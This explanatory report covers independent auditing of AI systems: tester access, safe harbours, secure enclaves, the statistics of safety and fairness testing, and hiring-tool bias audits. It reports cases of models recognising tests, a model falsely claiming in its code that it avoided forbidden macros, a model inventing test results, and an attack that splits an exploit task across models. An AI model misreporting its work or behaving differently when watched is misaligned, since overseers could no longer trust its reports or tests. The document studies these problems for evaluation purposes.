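Independent testers whom the developer hasn't invited have more difficulty getting access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service banned much of what safety testers do, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees. In the United States, a company might also sue a tester under the main computer-hacking law, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

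Testers still risk losing their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access.

Cost is another obstacle, because fairness tests can take a great many queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries because it estimates which would be most informative. But the calculations take a lot of computing time, which the paper acknowledges conflicts with its aim of helping evaluators who have few resources.

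Outsiders also lack data on how people use these systems. Researchers can read many social media posts, but chatbot conversations are usually private. An outsider testing the hiring assistant could invent a thousand questions without knowing whether applicants ask anything similar. The vendor or the employer has the real questions and would have to remove personal details before sharing them.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

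A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed one with two parts in 2024. Under the legal part, a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Under the technical part, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and offers a transparent appeal if it does. In return, researchers protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

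The company should not be the only one to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance. They acknowledge that a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

Developers have adopted only parts of this. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though its exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that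 the standard builds partly on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. It could save companies from writing their own terms, but it protects researchers only when the company whose system they are testing adopts it. Someone testing the hiring assistant might need promises from both the vendor and the developer.

Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. It also calls for developers to accept reports of all kinds of flaws and to protect the people who report them.

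In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and built a shared one. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The new system has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their own systems to it.

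Security researchers have tried early versions of the system, but nobody has yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed faster. It also doesn't yet handle flaws that spread along a supply chain, so an applicant who reported a false answer might still have to work out whether the vendor or the developer should correct it.

### Examining a model without taking it away

Developers worry that auditors with deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The concern is reasonable, since even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design.

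One solution is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can examine the model but can't copy it. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Auditors could also read sensitive records on site under a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team. Placing evaluators inside a company for longer would raise further questions about who controls what they publish.

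Auditors can also work remotely. They write a program to analyse the model, the developer's server runs it, and they receive the results but not the weights. They can practise on a mock model first. Some requests would let an auditor reconstruct the weights from the results, so Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling disputes about what auditors may request.

A *secure enclave* protects both the developer and the auditor by running the test in isolated hardware that neither can look inside. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the test, and the hardware confirms which program is running. The enclave then releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass the test.

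Enclaves can't yet handle every kind of audit. Seth and Sankarapu think some white-box analyses are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but a full analysis of models with over 405 billion is not. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Even a successful enclave audit wouldn't by itself prove that the audited model is the one the public uses.

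### The least access each claim needs

The table applies these levels to claims that the vendor and the developer might make.

| Claim | Least access needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of the assistant's answers about ranking are false | Black-box access to the assistant, real questions from applicants, the ranking rules | Whether the vendor or the developer caused the errors |
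| The percentages of women and men who reach a recruiter differ by at most three points | The employer's records of qualified applicants, their sex and who reached a recruiter | What caused any difference |
| A one-year career gap pushes at most 1% of successful CVs below the cut-off | Black-box access to the ranking, with the employer's criteria and cut-off | How the ranking treats other signs of illness |
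| The vendor set its limits before the tests | Dated records, and interviews if the records are unclear | Whether the limits are reasonable |
| The developer's model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a test set | Black-box access to the tested version, the prompts, the scoring rules | How often the vendor's adapted version refuses |
| The developer's model can't give serious help with a weapon | Black-box access without filters or refusal training, fine-tuning, the developer's own test results | Whether a better method would bring out the ability |
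| The developer's model has no hidden aim | White-box access and training records | Whether an aim has escaped current methods |

Nobody needs the model's weights to check the vendor's three original claims. The employer already has the records needed to check the claim about women and men. For the other two, the purchase contract could give the employer a test copy of the assistant with its own settings, the ranking rules, a sample of real questions, and permission to send thousands of queries. The employer should also confirm that the developer's terms allow this testing, because the vendor can't waive another company's rules. An applicant has no such contract, so she can ask the assistant as many questions as it will answer, but she can't tell which answers are false without the ranking rules.

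## Testing a safety claim

Once the employer has a test copy of the hiring assistant, testing a safety claim takes six steps: defining exactly what is claimed, choosing tests that represent real use, running them on both the finished product and the model alone, scoring the answers, estimating the uncertainty, and stating what the results imply about the claim. A mistake at any step can make an unsafe product look safe.

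### Choosing the questions

Many safety tests report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that testers got a model to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rate means little until the testers define success, state which requests they care about, and specify what an attacker may do. If one attack succeeds on 65% of the requests tested and another on 40%, the testers can conclude that the first is more dangerous only if they have reason to think the result extends to other requests.

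The hiring vendor claims that at most 2% of the assistant's answers about ranking are false, so the best test set is a random sample of real applicant questions. The employer can add questions on a risky subject such as illness, as long as it weights that subject by its share of real questions when it calculates the overall rate.

Some published test sets don't match their labels. Chouldechova and colleagues read a set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. The scores were already a warning sign, since the models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests even when testers used no attack.

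The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, keeps some of its tasks secret and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the tasks SecureBio shares. If the model does much better on the shared tasks, they were probably in its training data. SecureBio also puts *canary strings*, distinctive sequences of characters, into its test files. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on the file. The employer could take a simpler precaution and use questions that applicants asked after the vendor finished training.

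Weak effort by testers is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. If its scores are still rising as they improve these conditions, they haven't found its limit, and a low score doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Readers can seldom check how hard the testers tried. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the published results for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, included the test plan or the limits set for the agent.

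### Testing the model and the finished product

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, shows how much a system prompt can affect a model's safety. Testers sent the model harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. With the prompt from Anthropic's chat product, it responded harmlessly to 99.53%, so harmful responses fell from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5. The prompt also made the model refuse 0.34% of harmless requests, up from none.

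Both figures leave out other safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as filters that monitor conversations as they happen.

Safeguards can make a product worse in some respects. When certain filters detect a risky request, Anthropic's system hands the conversation to a less capable model. When Anthropic repeated its behaviour tests with the filters on, results were slightly worse on several measures because the replacement model sometimes behaved worse than Fable 5.1.

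Attackers can also combine models. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known software flaws, and never succeeded with that model alone. But in four sessions, the testers split the task into innocent-looking requests and completed an attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have done about as well by themselves.

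Readers can't always tell from published reports which version or which parts of a system the developer tested. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, noted for only four that they had run their final biological and chemical safety tests on the version they released. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the red team had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

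### Scoring the answers

When another language model judges the answers, its mistakes distort the recorded failure rate. If r is the true failure rate, c the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures, then on average:

recorded rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Each system fulfils half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the recorded rates are 46% and 60%. This could happen if the judge labelled as harmful 76% of the first system's harmful responses and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% of the second system's harmful responses and 30% of its safe ones. In practice, earlier researchers found that their judges often labelled one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful,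 an error that was rare with other models.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

r = (recorded rate − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a judge records failures on 6% of prompts and catches 90% of real failures. The true failure rate is about 3.4% if the judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers, and about 5.6% if it wrongly flags only 1%.

To estimate these error rates, people should re-score a random sample of answers from each product, including some that passed. One overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because a judge's accuracy can vary with the model it grades. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design genetic experiments, a second AI judge agreed with the recorded outcomes about 84% of the time for one model and 97% for another. The judge also declined to grade 63 of the 450 attempts because of its safety policy. In a safety test, such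 refusals could bias the result, since the ungraded answers may well be the most harmful ones.

### Comparing attack success rates

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. But the established attack got one answer to each request, while the new attack got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful.

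If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison can't show which attack is better, because repetition alone could account for much of the difference.

To test the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent one of Meta's older Llama 2 models a set of supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each. They used no special attack, only a setting that made the model's answers highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different judges.

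A vendor that reports an attack success rate should state how many attempts the attacker had. An applicant trying to extract someone else's CV from the hiring assistant can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the vendor claims that the assistant reveals one applicant's CV to another in fewer than one in a million conversations. The employer runs 3,000 independent test conversations and sees no leaks. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

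p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 conversations, the upper bound is about 0.1%. The result is therefore compatible with no leaks at all, but also with as many as 1,000 leaks per million conversations, a thousand times the rate the vendor claims.

| Failure rate the vendor wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
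| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

An assistant that meets the claim could easily leak a CV during testing. If it leaked one in every two million conversations on average, half the claimed limit, there would be a 78% chance of at least one leak in three million trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the employer asks 100 questions 30 times each, and the wording of a question completely determines whether the assistant leaks a CV, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The upper bound on the leak rate is then about 3%.

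Testers can save effort by concentrating on risky cases. If leaks happen only when applicants ask about other candidates, and 1% of conversations are of this kind, then testing 30,000 such conversations without a leak would support the one-in-a-million claim. But testers need to know where the failures are to do this, and that is often what they are trying to find out.

Redesigning the product would be much cheaper in this case. If the surrounding software gives the assistant access only to the CV of the applicant it is talking to, the employer can check that restriction directly instead of running three million conversations.

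### Stating what follows

The conclusion should cover only the system, uses and attacks that the testers tried. If the testers were looking for the weakest point, a leaked CV doesn't show how often leaks happen. Chouldechova and colleagues think this kind of search is valuable even when it produces no meaningful rate.

Some tests don't support a conclusion either way. Anthropic tested how well a version of its September model without safeguards could run an online manipulation campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the score was close to the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people.

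### Why absence claims are hardest

One success proves that a model has an ability, but a claim that it lacks one depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. It is even harder to show that a model has no hidden aim or tendency to deceive, because it might behave well only when it detects a test. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides such a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it.

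Suppose a checker initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If such a model would recognise every test and behave well, a clean record is equally likely with or without the aim, so even three million clean trials would leave the checker's estimate at 10%.

The result is very different if the model sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose it has an independent 1% chance of missing each test, and reveals its aim whenever it does. Then 300 clean trials would reduce the checker's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often models recognise tests, and on whether recognising a test changes what they do.

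### How often models recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and outsiders often see only part of its reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), asking the model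 afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while answering the original prompt.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In behaviour tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised it was being tested, mostly without mentioning this in its answer. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate was only about 0.3% in ordinary use by Anthropic's staff, so the signal doesn't seem to be just noise.

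The rate depends on the unit counted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29%, which appears to be based on whole conversations instead of single turns. Rates were particularly high in scenarios about shutdown, agents with a lot of freedom, and the discovery of wrongdoing, the situations in which a hidden aim would matter most.

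Other models show similar signs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using each model's internal activity. The classifiers scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at different rates when they appeared to be in a test, with one percentage point as the cut-off for a difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model.

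Anthropic tested for a causal effect by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, while the effects on deception and self-preservation were limited. Even with the patterns suppressed, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did normally. This suggests that recognising tests made the model's results look somewhat better but doesn't account for most of its good behaviour.

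Developers sometimes decide that a test's results are unreliable because the model recognized that it was being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's responses had often referred to being in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

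### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but they complain that regulators and the public often treat such claims as better supported than they are.

The vendor's claim about false answers needn't be fragile, because an employer with the right access can repeat the test, which measures the answers themselves. A claim that the developer's model has no hidden aim would be fragile if it rested only on good behaviour in tests, even if anyone could repeat those tests.

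One objection is that other industries manage dangerous products without understanding every internal detail. Regulators accept tests and safety cases for aircraft and medical devices, so perhaps AI regulators should too. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how these products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. They agree that behavioural tests are enough for many ordinary claims, including claims about resistance to specified errors, the presence of an ability, and bias between groups. Such claims cover most of what an employer wants to know about a hiring assistant.

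A second objection is that developers could limit the damage a model can do, whatever its aims, for example by restricting the assistant to one applicant's CV. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful, but point out that they don't show whether the model has a hidden aim. This hardly matters for the hiring vendor if the restriction works, but it matters more for a developer that gives its model broad access to its internal computer systems.

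Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't prove that a model has no hidden aim. But research on test recognition gives little reason to think that current models recognise every test and change their behaviour each time. Clean results from varied, realistic tests should therefore reduce a checker's concern somewhat, although nobody can yet reliably say by how much.

### Evidence from inside the model

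A model's internals can show differences that don't appear in its answers. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Anthropic's tool described the line as a trick to mislead whoever checked the work, but the model's written output never mentioned this.

In another case, an early version of Anthropic's September model wrote that one of two game strategies had won in its test runs. The model could not run the game, and the tool described the claimed result as invented. A reader who saw only the answer might have believed it.

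These descriptions can be wrong too. In the Mythos Preview tests, a second method for detecting recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of internal evidence for claims such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons":

1. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether it will refuse.
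2. An experiment that switches off particular components and checks whether refusals then fall.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the training produced the relevant pattern.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the checker would publish its result even if it could not reproduce the developer's findings. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one alone, but a developer could still train a model to produce the expected patterns. Seth and Sankarapu suggest a voluntary trial, and think regulators should ask for narrower claims if it fails. Their example concerns something the model reliably does, so a successful trial would not show how to prove that a model has no hidden aim.

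### The Claude Mythos Preview release

Anthropic limited the April 2026 release of Mythos Preview to defensive computer security work, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In its public account of the tests, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model. Two British bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS, published evaluations.

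Anthropic disclosed several things that weakened its own case. Late in testing, it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It wasn't confident that it had found them all. The model also did so well on many objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and on its staff's impressions of the model, which it described as subjective and not necessarily reliable.

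Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety findings, partly because of the redactions. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic also relied heavily on internal methods to measure the model's abilities. To repeat the work, an outsider would have needed the model, the unpublished tests and the tool for reading the model's internal activity, and even then couldn't have reproduced the staff's impressions.

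The conclusion that risks were low was therefore fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition. The outside evaluations are still useful, because testers who use their own methods can catch errors that a developer would repeat. But those evaluations covered particular risks, and Anthropic made the overall judgement itself.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from the case that testing before release can't be the main way to control such models. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents, and requiring periodic reauthorisation.

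## Testing a fairness claim

The hiring vendor claims that, for one employer and one kind of job, the shares of women and men who reach a recruiter differ by at most three percentage points. The developer of the underlying model can't give a similar figure that holds for every customer, because customers use the model for different things.

### Why a general-purpose model has no single fairness score

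Fairness researchers broadly agree that a system's fairness depends on its context. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that a general-purpose model has no fixed context. One customer might use it to rank CVs, and another to search old property deeds for clauses that barred people of certain races from living in a house. A developer that trained its model never to produce racist language could make it useless for finding those clauses.

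Even for one kind of harm, the score depends heavily on the test. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four types of prompt and counted the texts that contained stereotyped words. For the group with the worst result, the rate was 23% when the model was asked to continue a story, 6.5% for a description of a job applicant, and 4% for a memo from a personnel department. An auditor who set the limit at 5% would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos.

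The result also depends on what the tester counts. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes a test of two models on requests for career advice from people of different ages, genders and nationalities. Neither model refused anybody, but the tone of the advice, such as how encouraging it was, varied between groups. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this variation and call both models fair. The test used only 30 prompts per identity, so small differences may be due to chance.

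### Three measures that can disagree

The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. US federal agencies have used a *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

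A tool has *equal error rates* if it rejects the same share of suitable applicants in each group and accepts the same share of unsuitable ones. Employers rarely have the data to check this, because they never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

In a *counterfactual test*, a tester changes one detail of an application, such as the name or dialect, and checks whether the result changes. The vendor's claim about career gaps is based on this kind of test.

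A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 38 of the women would do it well. A tool that selected exactly those 88 people would make no errors, but its selection-rate ratio would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. To select 44 people from each group, it would have to reject six suitable men and accept six unsuitable women. It would then reject 12% of the suitable men and none of the suitable women.

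Counterfactual tests can also conflict with comparisons of selection rates. A tool that ignores names will pass a test that swaps men's names for women's. But if it marks applicants down for career gaps, and more women have them, it will still select fewer women. The vendor could correct this by adding points to women's scores, but the tool would then fail the name test.

Selection rates are the easiest of the three measures for an employer to check, but counterfactual tests are better at showing whether a particular detail affects the result.

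### How many applicants a comparison needs

Suppose the employer wants to know whether a tool really selects 50% of men and 45% of women, or whether the gap is chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, the number of applicants it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 50% and 45%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 applicants per group. With only 200 in each group, the employer would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference.

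The selection-rate ratio here is 0.9, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Yet 78 more of the 1,560 women would get an interview if women were selected at the men's rate. At a small employer, a tool that treats men and women equally can easily fail the rule by chance. If it gives 50 men and 50 women the same 50% chance of an interview, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 about one time in four.

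Testing the vendor's three-point limit takes even more data, because the upper end of the confidence interval has to be within the limit. When about 30% of applicants reach a recruiter, the employer needs roughly 1,800 qualified women and 1,800 qualified men to support the claim, even if it finds no difference between them. If it finds a one-point difference, it needs about 4,000 of each. Many employers won't get that many applications for customer service jobs in six months, so the claim will remain unresolved for them.

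### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Suppose a tool scores applicants from two groups. Both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.1 standard deviation lower. This difference is small enough that a random member of the lower-scoring group would still outscore a random member of the other group about 47% of the time.

If the cut-off is c standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

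selection-rate ratio = [1 − Φ(c + 0.1)] / [1 − Φ(c)]

| Selected from higher-scoring group | Selected from lower-scoring group | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 26.6% | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule until the employer becomes very selective, and then fails it. Under the vendor's three-point limit, it fails at selection rates of 50% and 30% but passes at 5% and 1%. As the employer becomes more selective, the ratio between the groups' selection rates falls because a small difference in average scores matters more among the highest scores, while the gap in percentage points shrinks because few people from either group are selected.

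So an employer can change the verdict by changing the cut-off, even if the model stays the same. A vendor should report both the ratio and the gap at every cut-off its customers are likely to use. Checking a strict cut-off against real applicants is harder, because telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.76% takes about 24,000 people in each group.

### What recent audits of language models found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

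The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women over men. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but they didn't test this and had only one older model for comparison.

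Most of these gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which answered yes about 25% of the time, with a rate 5.8 points higher for women than for men. The rate for men was therefore about 0.79 times the rate for women, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of 0.16 points, but it accepted one applicant and rejected the other in 2,803 pairs. It accepted the applicant with the white name in 1,382 of these pairs and the one with the Black name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out. Nearly half of its "yes" answers went to an applicant whose counterpart it had rejected. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same request. When the vendor tests career gaps, it should therefore submit some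 CVs twice without changes to see how often the ranking still changes.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) is based on 86,000 queries to language models about negotiating a job offer. In the larger of its two experiments, four models advised candidates who were identical except for a male or female name. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts included nothing about family or preferences.

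Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar salary gap when they ran 2,484 CVs through five models. Every model gave the male versions of the CVs a higher average salary estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%. Gao and colleagues also audited one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, and found that it favoured women for interviews. A tester who looked only at interviews would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the model from one who looked only at salaries.

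However, Keita and colleagues changed more than the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. They reran 300 CVs on four models with the same wording for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models when the models played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. The wording therefore caused much of the original gap.

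A person's dialect, like their name, can be a clue to their background. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and others in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. The hiring assistant reads applicants' questions as well as their CVs, so a test that changes only names could miss bias based on dialect.

### Results that come from the test itself

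A badly designed test can create or hide a difference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to compare pairs of CVs. When forced to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever applicant came first, and the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

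Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. They made 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place. That was roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, though chance could explain the difference between the two effects.

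Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to some of the results to check that they weren't missing a real effect. Their method reliably detected the larger biases but not the smallest. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty of more than about 0.05 of a place. They couldn't rule out penalties that small in lending or triage.

Models also recognise obvious fairness tests. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and always ranked the applicants equally. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. Spreading the names across stronger and weaker applications made the purpose of the test much less obvious. An employer testing the hiring assistant should also spread the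 names this way, change the order of applicants and allow ties.

### Missing demographic data and privacy

To calculate a selection-rate ratio, the employer needs to know each applicant's group, and many applicants don't say. Gerchick and colleagues show how much this can matter. If a group has s known selections among a known applicants, and x other applicants didn't state their group, its true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

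s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower end of the range assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them. The upper end assumes that they all belonged to it and that the tool selected them. Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known women and 50 of 100 known men, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 37.5% or as high as 54.2%. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, but if the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08.

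The people who left the question blank are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the true range is probably narrower. The employer could narrow it further by reporting how many of those people it selected.

Asking for more data can put people's privacy at risk. Raman and colleagues warn that collecting or guessing people's identities can expose non-citizens and gay or transgender people, among others, to surveillance. They recommend keeping the information separate from other records and letting only auditors and public agencies see it. If a group is small, even a table of totals might identify someone in it. An employer can leave out that group's figures, but it should say that it has done so.

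Removing names from CVs doesn't stop models from inferring applicants' backgrounds. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of CVs that listed the same language and differed only in details such as hobbies and community work. On average, the models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint they were right between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. Even so, the scores they gave minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. An employer that deleted the names and kept no separate record would have no way to check whether its own model used applicants' backgrounds in scoring them.

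### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish fairness figures for hiring software. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which applies when an employer uses software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the software for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

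The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law.

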